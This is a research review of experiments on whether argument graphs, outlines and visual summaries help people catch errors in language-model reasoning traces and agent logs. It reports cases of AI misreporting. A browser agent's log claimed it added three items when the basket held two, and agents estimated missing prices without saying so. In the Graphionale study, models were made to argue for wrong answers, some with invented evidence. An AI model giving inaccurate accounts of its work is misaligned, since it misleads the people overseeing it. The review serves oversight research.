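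Participants complained that boxes containing whole sentences felt like reading the text again, and that unlabeled lines left them unsure whether one claim supported another or counted against it. The order of the argument often didn't suit them, because they wanted to rule out the bad options first and then compare the rest. Large graphs were tiring to drag around the screen, and one participant suggested three or four layers with three to five nodes in each, or 9 to 20 nodes in total.

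Graphionale shortens each claim to a few words, usually a subject, a relation and an object, such as "5am–6am", "walking toward" and "Statue of Liberty". The full sentence appears when the reader hovers over the box. Colour and line style distinguish support from objection, and readers can fold branches away. These choices make a graph quicker to scan, but they also hide wording that an auditor may need. Readers of the graph may have to hover over boxes or unfold branches to find qualifications that the text version shows in full.

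### Arguments written for a given answer

In Graphionale, GPT-5.4 received a puzzle together with an answer and built an argument map leading to that answer, so the arguments are not reasoning traces. The system then turned the map into either a graph or text, so both versions made the same claims. The text was already well organised, with headings for the main sub-conclusions, bullet points for the premises, and connecting words such as "because" and "however".

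Wang and colleagues produced flawed arguments by picking a wrong answer at random and having the model argue for it. Two people examined 60 of these arguments before the main experiment. Half drew a wrong conclusion from valid evidence, 43% included false or invented evidence, and 17% left out a necessary constraint. Some had more than one of these faults. The faults were almost entirely absent from 120 arguments for right answers.

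Errors that a model makes when told to defend an arbitrary answer may differ from the ones it makes on its own. A model's own errors usually start from a plausible misreading, and the rest of the argument may hold together. To reach an arbitrary answer, a model has to include a faulty step, which may be easier to spot. If so, the experiment overstates how useful both graphs and text would be for auditing natural errors. On the other hand, a model told which answer to reach may write more persuasively than one that is simply mistaken.

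Because the model started from the answer, a reader who finds a flaw learns that this argument fails, but learns nothing about how the model would have reached an answer by itself.

### Puzzles in words and puzzles in pictures

The main experiment recruited 204 American adults online. Each solved 15 puzzles of one kind and saw all the arguments in one format. For example, one type of verbal puzzle listed what somebody did at other times and asked when they could have visited a park, and another asked what order seven objects stood in. The visual puzzles showed a grid of shapes with one panel missing and asked which option completed it.

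Participants first answered alone, then read the model's argument and gave a final answer. Five of the 15 arguments led to a wrong answer. Participants who got more than 70% of their answers right earned a bonus for each correct answer. These bonuses, which were larger on two of the puzzles where the model was wrong, gave participants a reason to check the arguments.

Wang and colleagues measured over-trust and under-trust separately. They also counted how often people corrected the model by rejecting its wrong answer and giving the right one. A decision is appropriate if the person accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one.

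| Graph minus text, in percentage points | Verbal puzzles | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a wrong answer (over-trust) | −14.4 | about +11, not significant |
| Corrected a wrong answer | +12.7 | −23.3 |
| Rejected a right answer (under-trust) | about +3, not significant | +18.6 |
| Made an appropriate decision | about +3, not significant | −16.5 |

The approximate figures are calculated from the study's regression coefficients. The reversal between verbal and visual puzzles is the best-supported finding, with strong statistical evidence on all four measures.

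The evidence for a benefit on verbal puzzles is weaker. Each person saw five wrong arguments, so a difference of 14.4 points means they followed about 0.7 fewer wrong answers. The p-values for over-trust and error correction are 0.033 and 0.040, and neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for testing four outcomes. Graphs did not reliably increase appropriate decisions overall, and people took about as long with them as with text.

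The evidence is stronger for the hard verbal puzzles, where graphs cut over-trust by 19.9 percentage points and raised error correction by 18.2 (p = 0.002 for both). But some of the gain seems to have come from people becoming more suspicious of the arguments in general. Four of the ten hard arguments were wrong, so the drop in over-trust alone should have raised the share of appropriate decisions by about 8 points. The share rose by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. This gap implies that people with graphs also rejected about 4 points more of the correct arguments.

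Wang and colleagues conclude that graphs help only when the reasoning is demanding enough. That fits the idea that graphs reduce the searching readers have to do, since hard puzzles have more to keep track of. But each person saw only one easy puzzle with a wrong argument, so the study could easily have missed a benefit on easy puzzles. Over-trust fell by 14.4 points overall. If that figure gives easy and hard puzzles equal weight, as such estimates usually do, over-trust fell by about 9 points on the easy puzzle.

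### Why graphs did harm on visual puzzles

On visual puzzles, people with graphs did worse at both difficulty levels. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between an abstract graph and a visual task. One sample graph label in their prompts is "color progression: 31 → 59 → 87", where the numbers stand for shades of grey. Nobody can confirm by eye that a square's shade is 59. Participants asked for highlighting on the pictures themselves.

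This can't fully explain why the graph did worse than the text, which was equally abstract. The text came from the same maps and made the same claims about shades and sizes, and more than a quarter of the people who read it on visual puzzles also asked for visual overlays.

They also argue that the graph gave people a false sense of understanding, so people stopped checking. People did spend less time on these puzzles with graphs (28.2 seconds) than with text (36.7 seconds). But they also rejected far more of the model's right answers with graphs, which would not have happened if the graph had only made the model more convincing.

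Alternatively, many people may have skimmed the short labels, never opened the full sentences and kept the answer they already had. That would explain the shorter times and the rejected right answers, but not why over-trust also seems to have risen. Comparing people's first and final answers would help distinguish these explanations, but the study's four measures use only the final answer.

### Who benefited

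The researchers also measured need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, by asking participants to rate four statements such as "Thinking is not my idea of fun". On verbal puzzles, people in the upper half of the scale followed wrong answers 19.5 points less often with graphs than with text. People in the lower half showed no reliable difference. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that a graph helps only readers who are willing to work through it.

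Their other results, however, suggest that people who enjoy thinking hard became more sceptical of the model when they saw a graph, without becoming better at telling when it was right. Across both kinds of puzzle, a graph reduced over-trust by about 14 points more for each standard deviation higher a person scored on need for cognition, but it also increased under-trust by about 7 points more. Each person saw five wrong arguments and ten right ones, so someone one standard deviation higher would follow about 0.7 fewer wrong answers and reject about 0.7 more right ones. These effects cancel out, and need for cognition made no reliable difference to how much graphs changed the share of appropriate decisions.

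That scepticism could still help an auditor. If accepting a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, it is worth rejecting more right answers to accept fewer wrong ones, unless wrong answers are rare.

### Preferring the less useful format

On both kinds of puzzle, the group that performed better was less satisfied with its format. On verbal puzzles, people given graphs were less satisfied than people given text, by 0.76 points on a seven-point scale. They also found the format less usable and thought they had learned less. On visual puzzles, people given graphs were more satisfied, by 0.74 points, and found the arguments more engaging and helpful. People given graphs reported more mental effort on both kinds of puzzle. Each person saw only one format, so nobody compared the two directly.

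Part of the dissatisfaction on verbal puzzles may have been with the model, since a graph that exposes a mistake makes the model look worse. Among people who used graphs, 23% on verbal puzzles and 6% on visual puzzles tied their confidence in the design to the accuracy of the model's reasoning. One wrote that "once it gets one thing wrong it's hard to follow the logic". Others complained about too many branches and asked for fewer nodes and shorter chains.

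In the maths study, by contrast, students rated the graph highest for understanding and satisfaction, and they also did best with it. Ratings therefore sometimes identify the format people do best with, but a developer who used them to choose a format for Graphionale's puzzles would have chosen wrongly both times. Lim and colleagues found a similar conflict when they compared plans and subproblems with plain step-by-step text.

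### What the two designs hold constant

Zhou and colleagues' study controls better for extra features. Its interactive text and its graph both have a summary, colours and step controls, so comparing them comes closest to testing the effect of the graph alone.

Graphionale controls better for organisation. The headings, bullet points and connecting words in its text show which premises belong to which sub-conclusion, so the graph's advantage on hard verbal puzzles is unlikely to come just from stating dependencies that the text left out. But the graph also has coloured links, shortened claims and folding branches, which the text lacks, and any of these could have produced the gain on verbal puzzles or the loss on visual ones.

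The tasks in the two studies also differed. The maths students had to audit the reasoning by judging an explanation and naming its faulty step, while Graphionale's participants only had to give an answer. A participant who solved the puzzle before seeing the model's argument, then ignored it, counts as having corrected the model. Random assignment should spread such people evenly between the formats, so the comparison is fair, but a higher correction rate doesn't prove that people found the flaw in the graph.

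The two studies also differ in their mix of sound and flawed reasoning. A reader who rejected everything would have scored 90% in the maths study but only 33% on appropriate decisions in Graphionale. A format that only makes readers more suspicious is therefore less likely to score well in Graphionale, where the overall gain on verbal puzzles was too small to be reliable.

A cleaner test would present the same arguments in three versions: a graph with full sentences, a graph with short labels, and text with the same short labels, colours and folding. Half the arguments would be sound, and the rest would contain errors that models had made unprompted. People would have to name the faulty claim or link. If the graph with short labels did no better than the matching text, the benefit would come from the shortening and folding. If both graphs beat that text, the benefit would come at least partly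 from the layout itself.

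## Plans and subproblems against plain step-by-step text

Most structured traces that people see are outlines rather than drawn graphs. They give either a plan followed by the working or a list of subproblems answered in order. Lim and colleagues tested whether such outlines help people check a model's reasoning, and found that readers located errors best in a plain prose chain of thought. This seems to contradict the gains from graphs found by Zhou and colleagues on school maths and by Wang and colleagues on verbal puzzles.

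### Six ways of writing out a solution

Lim and colleagues gave GPT-5 the same problems under six different prompts:

- **Direct answer:** the question alone, with no request for reasoning.
- **Plain chain of thought:** the question followed by "Let's think step by step".
- **Sampled chains with a vote:** five separate chains, with the most common answer winning.
- **Plan then solve:** a plan, then its execution.
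- **Ordered subproblems:** up to six smaller questions, each answered with the help of the earlier answers.
- **Reusable template:** a general method for a type of problem, which the model retrieves and fills in.

The problems were school maths from GSM8K, factual questions that require combining several passages, and puzzles in logic and symbolic reasoning. Lim and colleagues kept only problems that GPT-5 answered correctly in all six formats, which left 27 of 140 candidates. The traces averaged just under four steps.

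They then planted one error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, in each of 42 traces and checked every trace by hand. The maths and logic problems had flawed traces in all six formats, but the factual questions had them only in the subproblem and template formats, where a fact could be changed cleanly within the trace.

Fifty people from university classes completed the study. Each worked on one kind of problem and read all six versions of three problems, in random order. They looked for important steps in one problem, searched for errors in another, and rated their trust in the reasoning for the third.

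| Format | Flawed traces flagged | Right step named | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25: 60.0% (41–77) | 3 of 24: 12.5% (4–31) |
| Plain chain of thought | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22: 95.5% (78–99) | 2 of 26: 7.7% (2–24) |
| Sampled chains with a vote | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41: 73.2% (58–84) | 13 of 104: 12.5% (7–20) |
| Plan then solve | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21: 57.1% (37–76) | 5 of 26: 19.2% (9–38) |
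| Ordered subproblems | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21: 90.5% (71–97) | 5 of 24: 20.8% (9–40) |
| Reusable template | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23: 52.2% (33–71) | 4 of 23: 17.4% (7–37) |

The ranges in brackets are rough 95% intervals, which assume that every judgement is independent. The voting format has more judgements because each participant judged three of its chains.

Readers flagged between 92% and 96% of the flawed traces in every format, but the formats differed in whether readers could locate the error. With plan then solve, nine of the 21 readers who named a step chose the wrong one.

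The localisation scores exclude readers who missed the error and readers who answered "I cannot determine", even though that answer counts as flagging the trace. Across all flawed traces, readers found the faulty step in 88% of plain traces, 73% of subproblem traces, 50% of planned traces and 44% of template traces.

### How strong the result is

The gap in localisation between plain text and plans is unlikely to be due to chance. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives p ≈ 0.004 for plans and p ≈ 0.002 for templates. The results for subproblems and plain text are too close to tell apart.

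The evidence on false alarms is much weaker. Readers wrongly flagged two sound plain traces (8%) and five sound subproblem traces (20%), a gap that would often arise by chance (p ≈ 0.24). Reliably detecting a difference of that size would take about 130 independent judgements of sound traces per format, five times as many as the study had.

Even the localisation result rests on very few texts. The 24 judgements of flawed plain traces cover only six traces, with about four readers each, and the same is true of plans. A couple of awkwardly placed errors in the planned solutions could therefore explain much of the gap. Those errors may have been unusual, since none of the 12 readers who found the right step in a planned solution chose the right description of the error, compared with 10 of the 21 who found the right step in plain text.

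Reading six versions of one problem in a row also makes auditing easier than usual, since an auditor normally has only one trace to read. A reader who has seen two sound versions knows the answer and can notice when the next version departs from it, which probably helps explain why detection was so high. The random order keeps this advantage from favouring one format.

Lim and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts changed length, wording and level of detail as well as structure. The template format was at a particular disadvantage because its library started with 21 templates for types of maths problem, and the model also had to use that library for factual questions and logic puzzles.

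Wording alone can affect an audit. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one model's moral judgement of a situation, with its reasoning in a hesitant, neutral or confident tone. Compared with neutral wording, phrases such as "without doubt" cut the odds that a reader would report an error by about 39%, which would lower a 60% reporting rate to about 48%. If the prompt for a format happens to produce more confident prose, the format could therefore look worse for auditing even when its structure has no effect.

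Lim and colleagues also planted no missing steps, which might be the kind of error a plan exposes best. A plan lists the steps in advance, so a reader could compare it with the working and notice that one is missing. Missing steps are hard to spot in ordinary prose. Park and colleagues found that readers reported an error in 39% of traces with an omission, compared with 69% of those with a contradiction and 16% of sound traces.

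### Readers disagreed about which steps mattered

An outline is supposed to make the important steps stand out. Lim and colleagues asked participants which step led most directly to the answer and which introduced an important supporting fact or rule. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when agreement is no better than chance.

| Format | Reported a shift in approach | Agreement on key step | Agreement on supporting step |
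|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 48% | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Plain chain of thought | 58% | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Sampled chains with a vote | 45% | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Plan then solve | 60% | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Ordered subproblems | 56% | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Reusable template | 64% | 0.11 | 0.09 |

Agreement was weak everywhere, and agreement on which step mattered most was weakest for subproblems and templates. Some of this disagreement may be reasonable. If an answer needs all four steps of a calculation, no single step matters most, and careful readers asked to pick one will disagree.

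The first column gives little reason to think that headings helped readers follow the structure. Lim and colleagues interpret it as a modest success for plans and templates, because more readers noticed where the reasoning changed direction. But the measure counts anyone who named a step, whether or not a shift occurred there. Readers reported shifts in plain text, which marks no boundary between planning and solving, almost as often as in planned solutions.

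### Preference and reliance

At the end of the study, participants chose the format they had found most helpful for evaluating a model's output. Plans received 13 votes, plain text and subproblems 11 each, and templates 7. Structured formats have a clear lead over plain text only when their votes are combined, since plans alone led by just two votes.

The divide is clearer on individual questions. When asked which format made them most confident in deciding whether to trust the reasoning, 31 of the 50 readers chose plans or subproblems and four chose plain text. But plain text got the most votes for understanding how the problem was solved (21) and for detecting errors (16), so readers were partly right about what helped them. They were also partly right about subproblems, which they voted best for showing where reasoning went wrong and which came second in the localisation test.

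Lim and colleagues warn that the preferred formats combine high trust with little willingness to verify, but the ratings give this limited support. On a five-point scale where 5 means "would not verify", plans averaged 2.64 and plain text 2.44, so readers leaned towards verifying both. With 50 people, a difference of 0.2 could be due to chance. Plain text also had the highest rating for reliance. The traces in this task contained no planted errors, so the ratings can't show which format leads people to trust wrong answers.

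He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, directly tested people's reliance on flawed plans. They gave 248 people step-by-step plans that a model had written for everyday tasks such as making payments and booking flights. For the three tasks with flawed plans, at most 27% of participants in any group judged the plan's trustworthiness correctly, and in one group only 3% did. One plan combined two actions in a single step, and the model then left out one of the transactions.

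Letting people edit the plans did not improve their judgement. Their edits slightly improved the plan with the double step but lowered the average quality of the three flawless plans from 5 out of 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8. The study by He and colleagues had no condition with unstructured text, so it shows that people often accept a flawed outline, but not that they would have been more careful with prose. *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports better results from a system that shows reasoning as an editable hierarchy of topics and lets users interrupt when errors arise. Its study had 16 participants, too few to establish error rates.

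An outline can also be organised around reasons for and against an answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this with 125 high-school graduates, who judged answers to difficult science and maths exam questions. Half the answers were wrong, and each person saw one type of explanation.

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
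|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75% | 54% |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, showing people the full trace raised their acceptance of right answers by 15 points and left their acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. This doesn't quite support the paper's conclusion that traces persuade people without informing them. People judged wrong answers most accurately when shown arguments on both sides, but the 7-point advantage over seeing the answer alone could be chance, because each figure rests on about 100 judgements.

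Their results do add to the doubts about using ratings to choose a format. People called the one-sided argument helpful 83% of the time and the full trace 57% of the time. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time and judged it correctly 56% of the time. When they found it unhelpful, those figures were 36% and 67%. Some people may have called a trace helpful because they already believed the answer.

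### Why the graph experiments can also be right

The graph experiments kept the content the same across formats, whereas Lim and colleagues had GPT-5 write a new solution for each format. Their structure is therefore closer to native structure, but their results don't separate the effect of the display from the effect of the prompt on the reasoning. Prompting for a plan might produce reasoning that is harder to audit in any interface. If so, converting a good plain solution into a graph could still help people audit it.

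An outline also leaves out the links that a graph draws. A heading shows which part of the solution a step belongs to, but not which earlier results the step uses. Plans and templates may even make localisation harder by mentioning the same operation twice, once in general terms and once in the working. A reader who sees that the reasoning went wrong then has two possible places for the error. This would fit the scores for plans and templates, where detection was high and localisation poor, and the scores for subproblems, which mostly state each result once. It would not explain why readers also did badly with direct answers.

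The two studies used "plain text" to mean different things. Lim and colleagues divided every trace into numbered steps and let readers pick one from a list. That format is closer to Zhou and colleagues' interactive text than to their ordinary paragraphs. The interactive text raised localisation by 13 points even though it showed no links, so Lim and colleagues' plain text was a harder baseline to beat.

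The other aids in Zhou and colleagues' interfaces could have helped or harmed. *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) tested colour alone by highlighting the facts in a model's answer that came from the question. Sixty-three students had up to two minutes to judge each answer. Highlighting cut their average time from 62 to 47 seconds and raised acceptance of right answers from 79% to 84%, but rejection of wrong answers fell from 72% to 55%. At those rates, highlighting improves overall accuracy only if the model is right more than about 75% of the time. Most of the explanations in Zhou and colleagues' study were wrong, so colour alone is unlikely to explain their gains. Their students also had to find the faulty step, which may have kept them from taking the colours as a sign that an explanation was accurate.

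The share of flawed traces could reverse the ranking in Lim and colleagues' study too. Nine in ten of Zhou and colleagues' explanations were flawed, while Lim and colleagues used roughly equal numbers of flawed and sound traces in most formats. If readers kept the same hit and false-alarm rates, their overall accuracy in judging traces would be:

| Share of traces that are flawed | Plain | Plan | Subproblems | Template |
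|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 92% | 94% | 91% | 95% |
| 10% | 92% | 82% | 80% | 84% |

Plans and templates would score slightly higher than plain text with Zhou and colleagues' mix of flawed and correct traces, but plain text would lead by 8 to 12 points with a model that is usually right. These figures are at least as uncertain as the false-alarm rates they depend on. The share of flawed traces can't explain the localisation scores, because those come only from flawed traces.

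An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by separately varying how the model writes its reasoning and how readers see it. A model would solve each problem once in plain steps and once from a plan. The researchers would show both solutions as numbered prose, as an outline and as a graph, with the same colours and controls. Each reader would see each problem only once. The errors would include missing steps, and some readers would get mostly sound solutions while others got mostly flawed ones.

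If readers still found planned solutions hard to audit as numbered prose, the problem would be what the prompt made the model write. The display would be at fault if plain solutions became harder to audit as outlines. If readers audited both kinds of solution better as graphs than as numbered prose, that would show that drawing the links helps. Comparing the two groups of readers would then show whether graphs still help when most of the reasoning is sound.

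## Long traces and agent logs: do visual summaries help people find errors?

The worked solutions in the experiments so far had only a handful of steps, but many real traces are far longer. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) mentions a small DeepSeek model that averages more than 15,000 tokens (words or parts of words) on maths questions. The 13 traces that Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) annotated for *When the Chain Breaks* average 156 sentences each.

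Several research groups have built visual summaries of long reasoning traces and AI agent logs. People generally find the summaries easier to use than raw text. Far fewer studies have measured whether the summaries help people find more errors, and their results conflict.

### Why length changes the task

Graphs should be more useful for longer traces, which take more searching, but a large graph does not fit in one view. Chen and colleagues' traces contain about 90 checkable steps each, while one participant in the Graphionale study wanted no more than about 20 nodes.

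Long traces also contain dead ends and corrections. A model may make a mistake in its tenth sentence, then discard that work and start again in the fortieth. The usual rule for short solutions is to name the earliest error, but here that error no longer affects the answer. The auditor of a long trace therefore also has to check whether the final answer still depends on the error.

Agent logs differ even more from worked solutions. An agent's log is mostly a list of the actions it took, such as opening web pages or editing files. Actions are neither true nor false, and the mistake may be an action the agent didn't take. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people asked an agent for every tuna appetiser on a recipe site. Most of the wrong results came from the agent not scrolling down to the appetiser section, and a graph of its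 actions has no node for that missing step.

People can also change what they count as a correct result. One participant noticed that the agent had found only five of the six recipes and decided that this was good enough.

### From raw text to a picture

Nobody can convert thousands of long traces by hand, so software splits each trace into steps, labels them, infers the links between them, writes summaries and draws the result. Each stage can introduce errors, and later stages build on them.

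ReTrace, by Felder and colleagues, splits a trace into steps at every line break, while ReasonDiag, by Chen and colleagues, splits it at every sentence. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) splits at words such as "Therefore" and "However", then merges any fragment shorter than 100 characters. A step that is too long may contain both a true claim and a false one, so a reader can't mark the whole step right or wrong. Steps that are too short fill the graph with trivial operations, a problem Chen and colleagues report in ReasonDiag.

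ReTrace uses a second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to sort the steps into four phases: defining the problem, reaching a first solution, checking it and stating the final answer. It also gives groups of steps within each phase a more specific label. In an example from Felder and colleagues, the reasoning model works out that Betty needs $5 more for a wallet, then rereads the question to check its understanding. ReTrace labels this rereading "Correction", although the model corrected nothing. Someone who saw only the label would think the model had found a mistake.

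Some labels also determine which steps get checked for errors. ReasonDiag sorts steps by whether they make a checkable claim and passes only those that do to its error checker. It therefore never checks a false claim that was mislabeled as uncheckable.

*REASONINGLENS* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows a trace at two levels. The upper level lists strategic moves, such as breaking up the problem or backtracking, and each move opens to show the detailed working. The researchers did not test the design with users, but they did test how well models convert traces into this form, using 130 long traces. On average, five models gave 75% of the nodes the right type, counting only nodes whose boundaries roughly matched the reference version.

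ReasonDiag uses GPT-5 to identify the earlier steps that each checkable step directly relies on. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which models found 90% of the true links. If misses are independent, a step that relies on two earlier steps would have an 81% chance of getting both links at that rate. In a trace with 90 such steps, about 17 would lack at least one link. Even a complete set of links may not match what influenced the model that produced the trace.

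Correct links wouldn't make every error visible either. Banfi and colleagues trained a classifier to judge steps from the shape of the graph, without their text. It recognised about two-thirds of the redundant steps but only 8% of the steps that another model had labelled as hallucinated. A false claim can have ordinary links. People can do better than the classifier by reading the text, but only if they open the node.

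A summary can hide an error without saying anything false. A summary of the clinic's fuel calculation could read, "The model sets aside the reserve, works out a running time of 12 hours and compares it with the power cut." That is accurate, but it doesn't show which amount of fuel the model divided. Summaries can also add a verdict. ReTrace's summary of the wallet problem says that the model "rigorously verified" its answer, which is Gemini's opinion of how well the model checked it.

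One of ReTrace's two displays draws every phase as a block of the same size, so a phase of three steps looks as important as one of a hundred. The other is a timeline that scales each phase by its number of steps, so a short but crucial phase can shrink to a sliver. Felder and colleagues point out both problems themselves.

Felder and colleagues had also planned a third display, a node-link diagram with arrows between the steps. Before the main study, they showed all three displays and the raw text to four experts, three in machine learning and one in visualisation. One expert liked the arrows, but the others preferred a clear reading order from left to right or top to bottom. The diagram had no advantage in dense traces, because links crossed and readers had to search across it, so the team dropped it.

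This decision was based on four people's opinions, not on how many errors they found. But it fits the prediction that a graph loses its advantage once readers have to search through it. ReasonDiag kept its node-link diagram, and its users had similar complaints. One said that with many crossing lines "it becomes impossible to tell which node connects to which".

### ReTrace: easier to read, but no better for judging answers

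The main ReTrace study had 18 participants, recruited through a university mailing list. Each saw three DeepSeek-R1 traces, one as raw text, one as blocks and one as a timeline. The problems were an arithmetic problem about selling hair clips, a history question based on a short passage and a logic puzzle about four houses. Participants could open the blocks and the timeline to read the original text.

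| | Raw text | Blocks | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged the model's answer correctly | 17 of 18 | 17 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Found the step where the model became confident | 11 of 18 | 13 of 18 | 8 of 18 |
| Median quality of their summary of the strategy (0–2) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Median error in estimating the share of steps spent on checking | 14.6 points | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |
| Median rating for ease (1–7) | 4 | 5 | 6 |

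Felder and colleagues conclude that the displays improved comprehension. Their only statistically significant evidence is that participants estimated how much of the trace was spent on checking more accurately with blocks than with raw text. But the displays print that share on the screen, so participants only had to read it off. Participants also wrote somewhat better summaries of the model's strategy with the two displays. This may be a real gain, though they could see the system's own summaries.

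The evidence is stronger that the displays felt easier. Participants rated the timeline significantly easier than raw text and reported a significantly lower workload with the blocks. Seventeen of the 18 preferred one of the displays to raw text, but participants did not finish reliably faster with the displays.

The study provides almost no evidence on whether people can find errors. None of the nine questions asked for a faulty step, only for redundant ones, and the problems were so easy that people could judge the answers without the trace. The reasoning was the same in every format, yet participants rated it as slightly more sound when they saw it as blocks. Felder and colleagues count this in favour of the display, but the same effect would be a drawback on a flawed trace.

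### ReasonDiag and its automatic flags

Chen and colleagues have software look for errors first. Their tool, ReasonDiag, checks factual claims with a web search. To check logic, it translates a step and its premises into a formal language and passes them to an automatic solver. ReasonDiag is deliberately strict. It flags a claim if the search finds no evidence or conflicting evidence, and even a small unstated assumption can make a step fail the logic check.

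In the 13 annotated traces, ReasonDiag flagged 80% of the erroneous steps on average, but only 31% of its flags were correct. GPT-5 with an ordinary prompt found 66% of the errors, and 43% of its flags were correct. At ReasonDiag's rates, a trace with 90 checkable steps and 10 errors would have about 26 flags, eight of them correct. Checking 26 steps is much less work than checking 90, but a reader who has learned to rely on the red flags will probably miss the two unflagged errors.

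Error propagation caused 44% of the false flags. When ReasonDiag wrongly rejects an early step, it also flags the steps that depend on it. One trace used the fact that any sum of consecutive whole numbers is a difference between two triangular numbers (the running totals 1, 3, 6, 10, 15 and so on), as in 4 + 5 = 15 − 6. ReasonDiag took a related but different statement from its web search as a refutation of this fact. This mistake led to 18 flagged steps in a row.

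Chen and colleagues argue that such runs take readers little effort to dismiss, because they can trace all the flags back to one early step. That should often work when the links are right. But even if readers dismissed every propagated false flag, only about 44% of the remaining flags would be correct, roughly the same as for GPT-5 with an ordinary prompt. Most false flags have other causes, and readers have to check those one by one.

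Error-detection software tends to be weakest on the errors that people also find hard. When Zhang and colleagues planted errors in their 130 traces, the best of their five models found 48% of the logical errors and the worst found 26%. The best model found 86% of the formal errors, such as bad arithmetic or syntax.

Sixteen people tried ReasonDiag on two flawed traces and then rated it. They gave it 6.25 out of 7 for locating erroneous steps and 5.44 for showing clearly how errors spread. These ratings show that users liked the system, but the paper does not report how many errors they found. Nobody in the study worked from plain text alone, so it did not test Chen and colleagues' claim that ReasonDiag helps people diagnose errors better than plain text does.

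Two of the sessions show how links might help. A mathematics student with a 97-step trace clicked on the final answer and followed the red links back to a subtraction in which the model had borrowed from the thousands column without reducing that digit. Another participant audited an answer about a baseball player's 1977 season. The model had first written that it wasn't sure of a statistic, but later steps repeated the figure as fact. He followed the links back to the original statement of uncertainty. Both errors were far from the conclusions they affected, which is where a graph should save the most searching. But the researchers chose which sessions to describe, and another participant said that working out the cause of an error still took a "fair amount of reasoning".

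### Overseeing an agent that uses a computer

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues measured error finding in three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company. They used Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser and shows its plan, actions and screenshots.

In the first study, people gave the agent three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. Another participant ordered a pizza with two side dishes and believed a log entry that the agent had added three items, but the basket held only two.

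The second study compared three shorter ways of presenting a finished task:

- **Flowchart:** the main actions as nodes, with arrows showing their order.
- **Citation:** a short written explanation whose underlined phrases open screenshots.
- **Specification:** a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy, plus a list of the assumptions the agent had made.

People responded correctly to 9 of 23 wrong answers with the flowchart, 12 of 23 with the citations and 15 of 23 with the specification. These numbers are small, and each format came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. People also took the longest with the specification, at almost nine minutes per task compared with six and a half for the others.

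The participants' comments suggest why the flowchart did badly. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". A flowchart makes a sensible plan easy to see, but an arrow from "find the ticket prices" to "calculate the saving" shows only the order of the steps, not whether the agent found the right prices. An argument map of the same task would have to list each price as a premise, which might expose the estimated one.

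For the third study, the researchers built a new interface around the specification. Each requirement and assumption linked to the part of the trace that supported it, and icons showed whether the agent had met each requirement. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the existing trace display. Half the answers were wrong. The counts below are calculated from the published averages.

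| | Existing display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Overall accuracy | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when catching a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People caught no more errors with the new interface than with the existing display. The small gain in accuracy comes entirely from two right answers that people rejected with the existing display but accepted with the new one. People who caught an error did so about 40 seconds faster with the new interface, though with so few participants this could be chance. Confidence rose most when people were wrong, and with the new interface they were more confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they caught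 one.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks beside the requirements contributed to this. The researchers wrote the checklists by hand but based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent had wrongly reported meeting it. They also let people use the browser freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the interfaces.

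### VibeTrace and recorded failures

The best result for a visual summary comes from VibeTrace, an interface for coding agents that Yan, Lei and colleagues describe in *From Watching to Steering* (November 2026). It draws an agent's work as a graph of actions such as reading a file, searching or running a command. Larger nodes represent actions that took longer, and red nodes represent actions that failed. Clicking a node opens the matching part of the conversation and log.

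Twenty people who had used coding agents answered ten multiple-choice questions about ten real traces. Each person saw five traces in VibeTrace and five as the ordinary text output of OpenCode, the agent that VibeTrace builds on. They answered 95% of the questions correctly with VibeTrace and 76% with the text. They took an average of 44 seconds with VibeTrace and 100 seconds with the text. Both differences were statistically significant.

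VibeTrace has an advantage over ReTrace and ReasonDiag because its nodes come from recorded actions. No model has to infer where a step begins or whether a command failed, which removes several stages where conversion can go wrong.

The test was also easier than an ordinary audit. For each trace, Yan and colleagues wrote a question about what the agent had done, where an error was or what had caused it, and gave a short list of possible answers. People therefore knew what to look for, while an auditor usually starts without knowing whether there is anything to find. The 95% score combines all the questions, so it doesn't measure error-finding alone.

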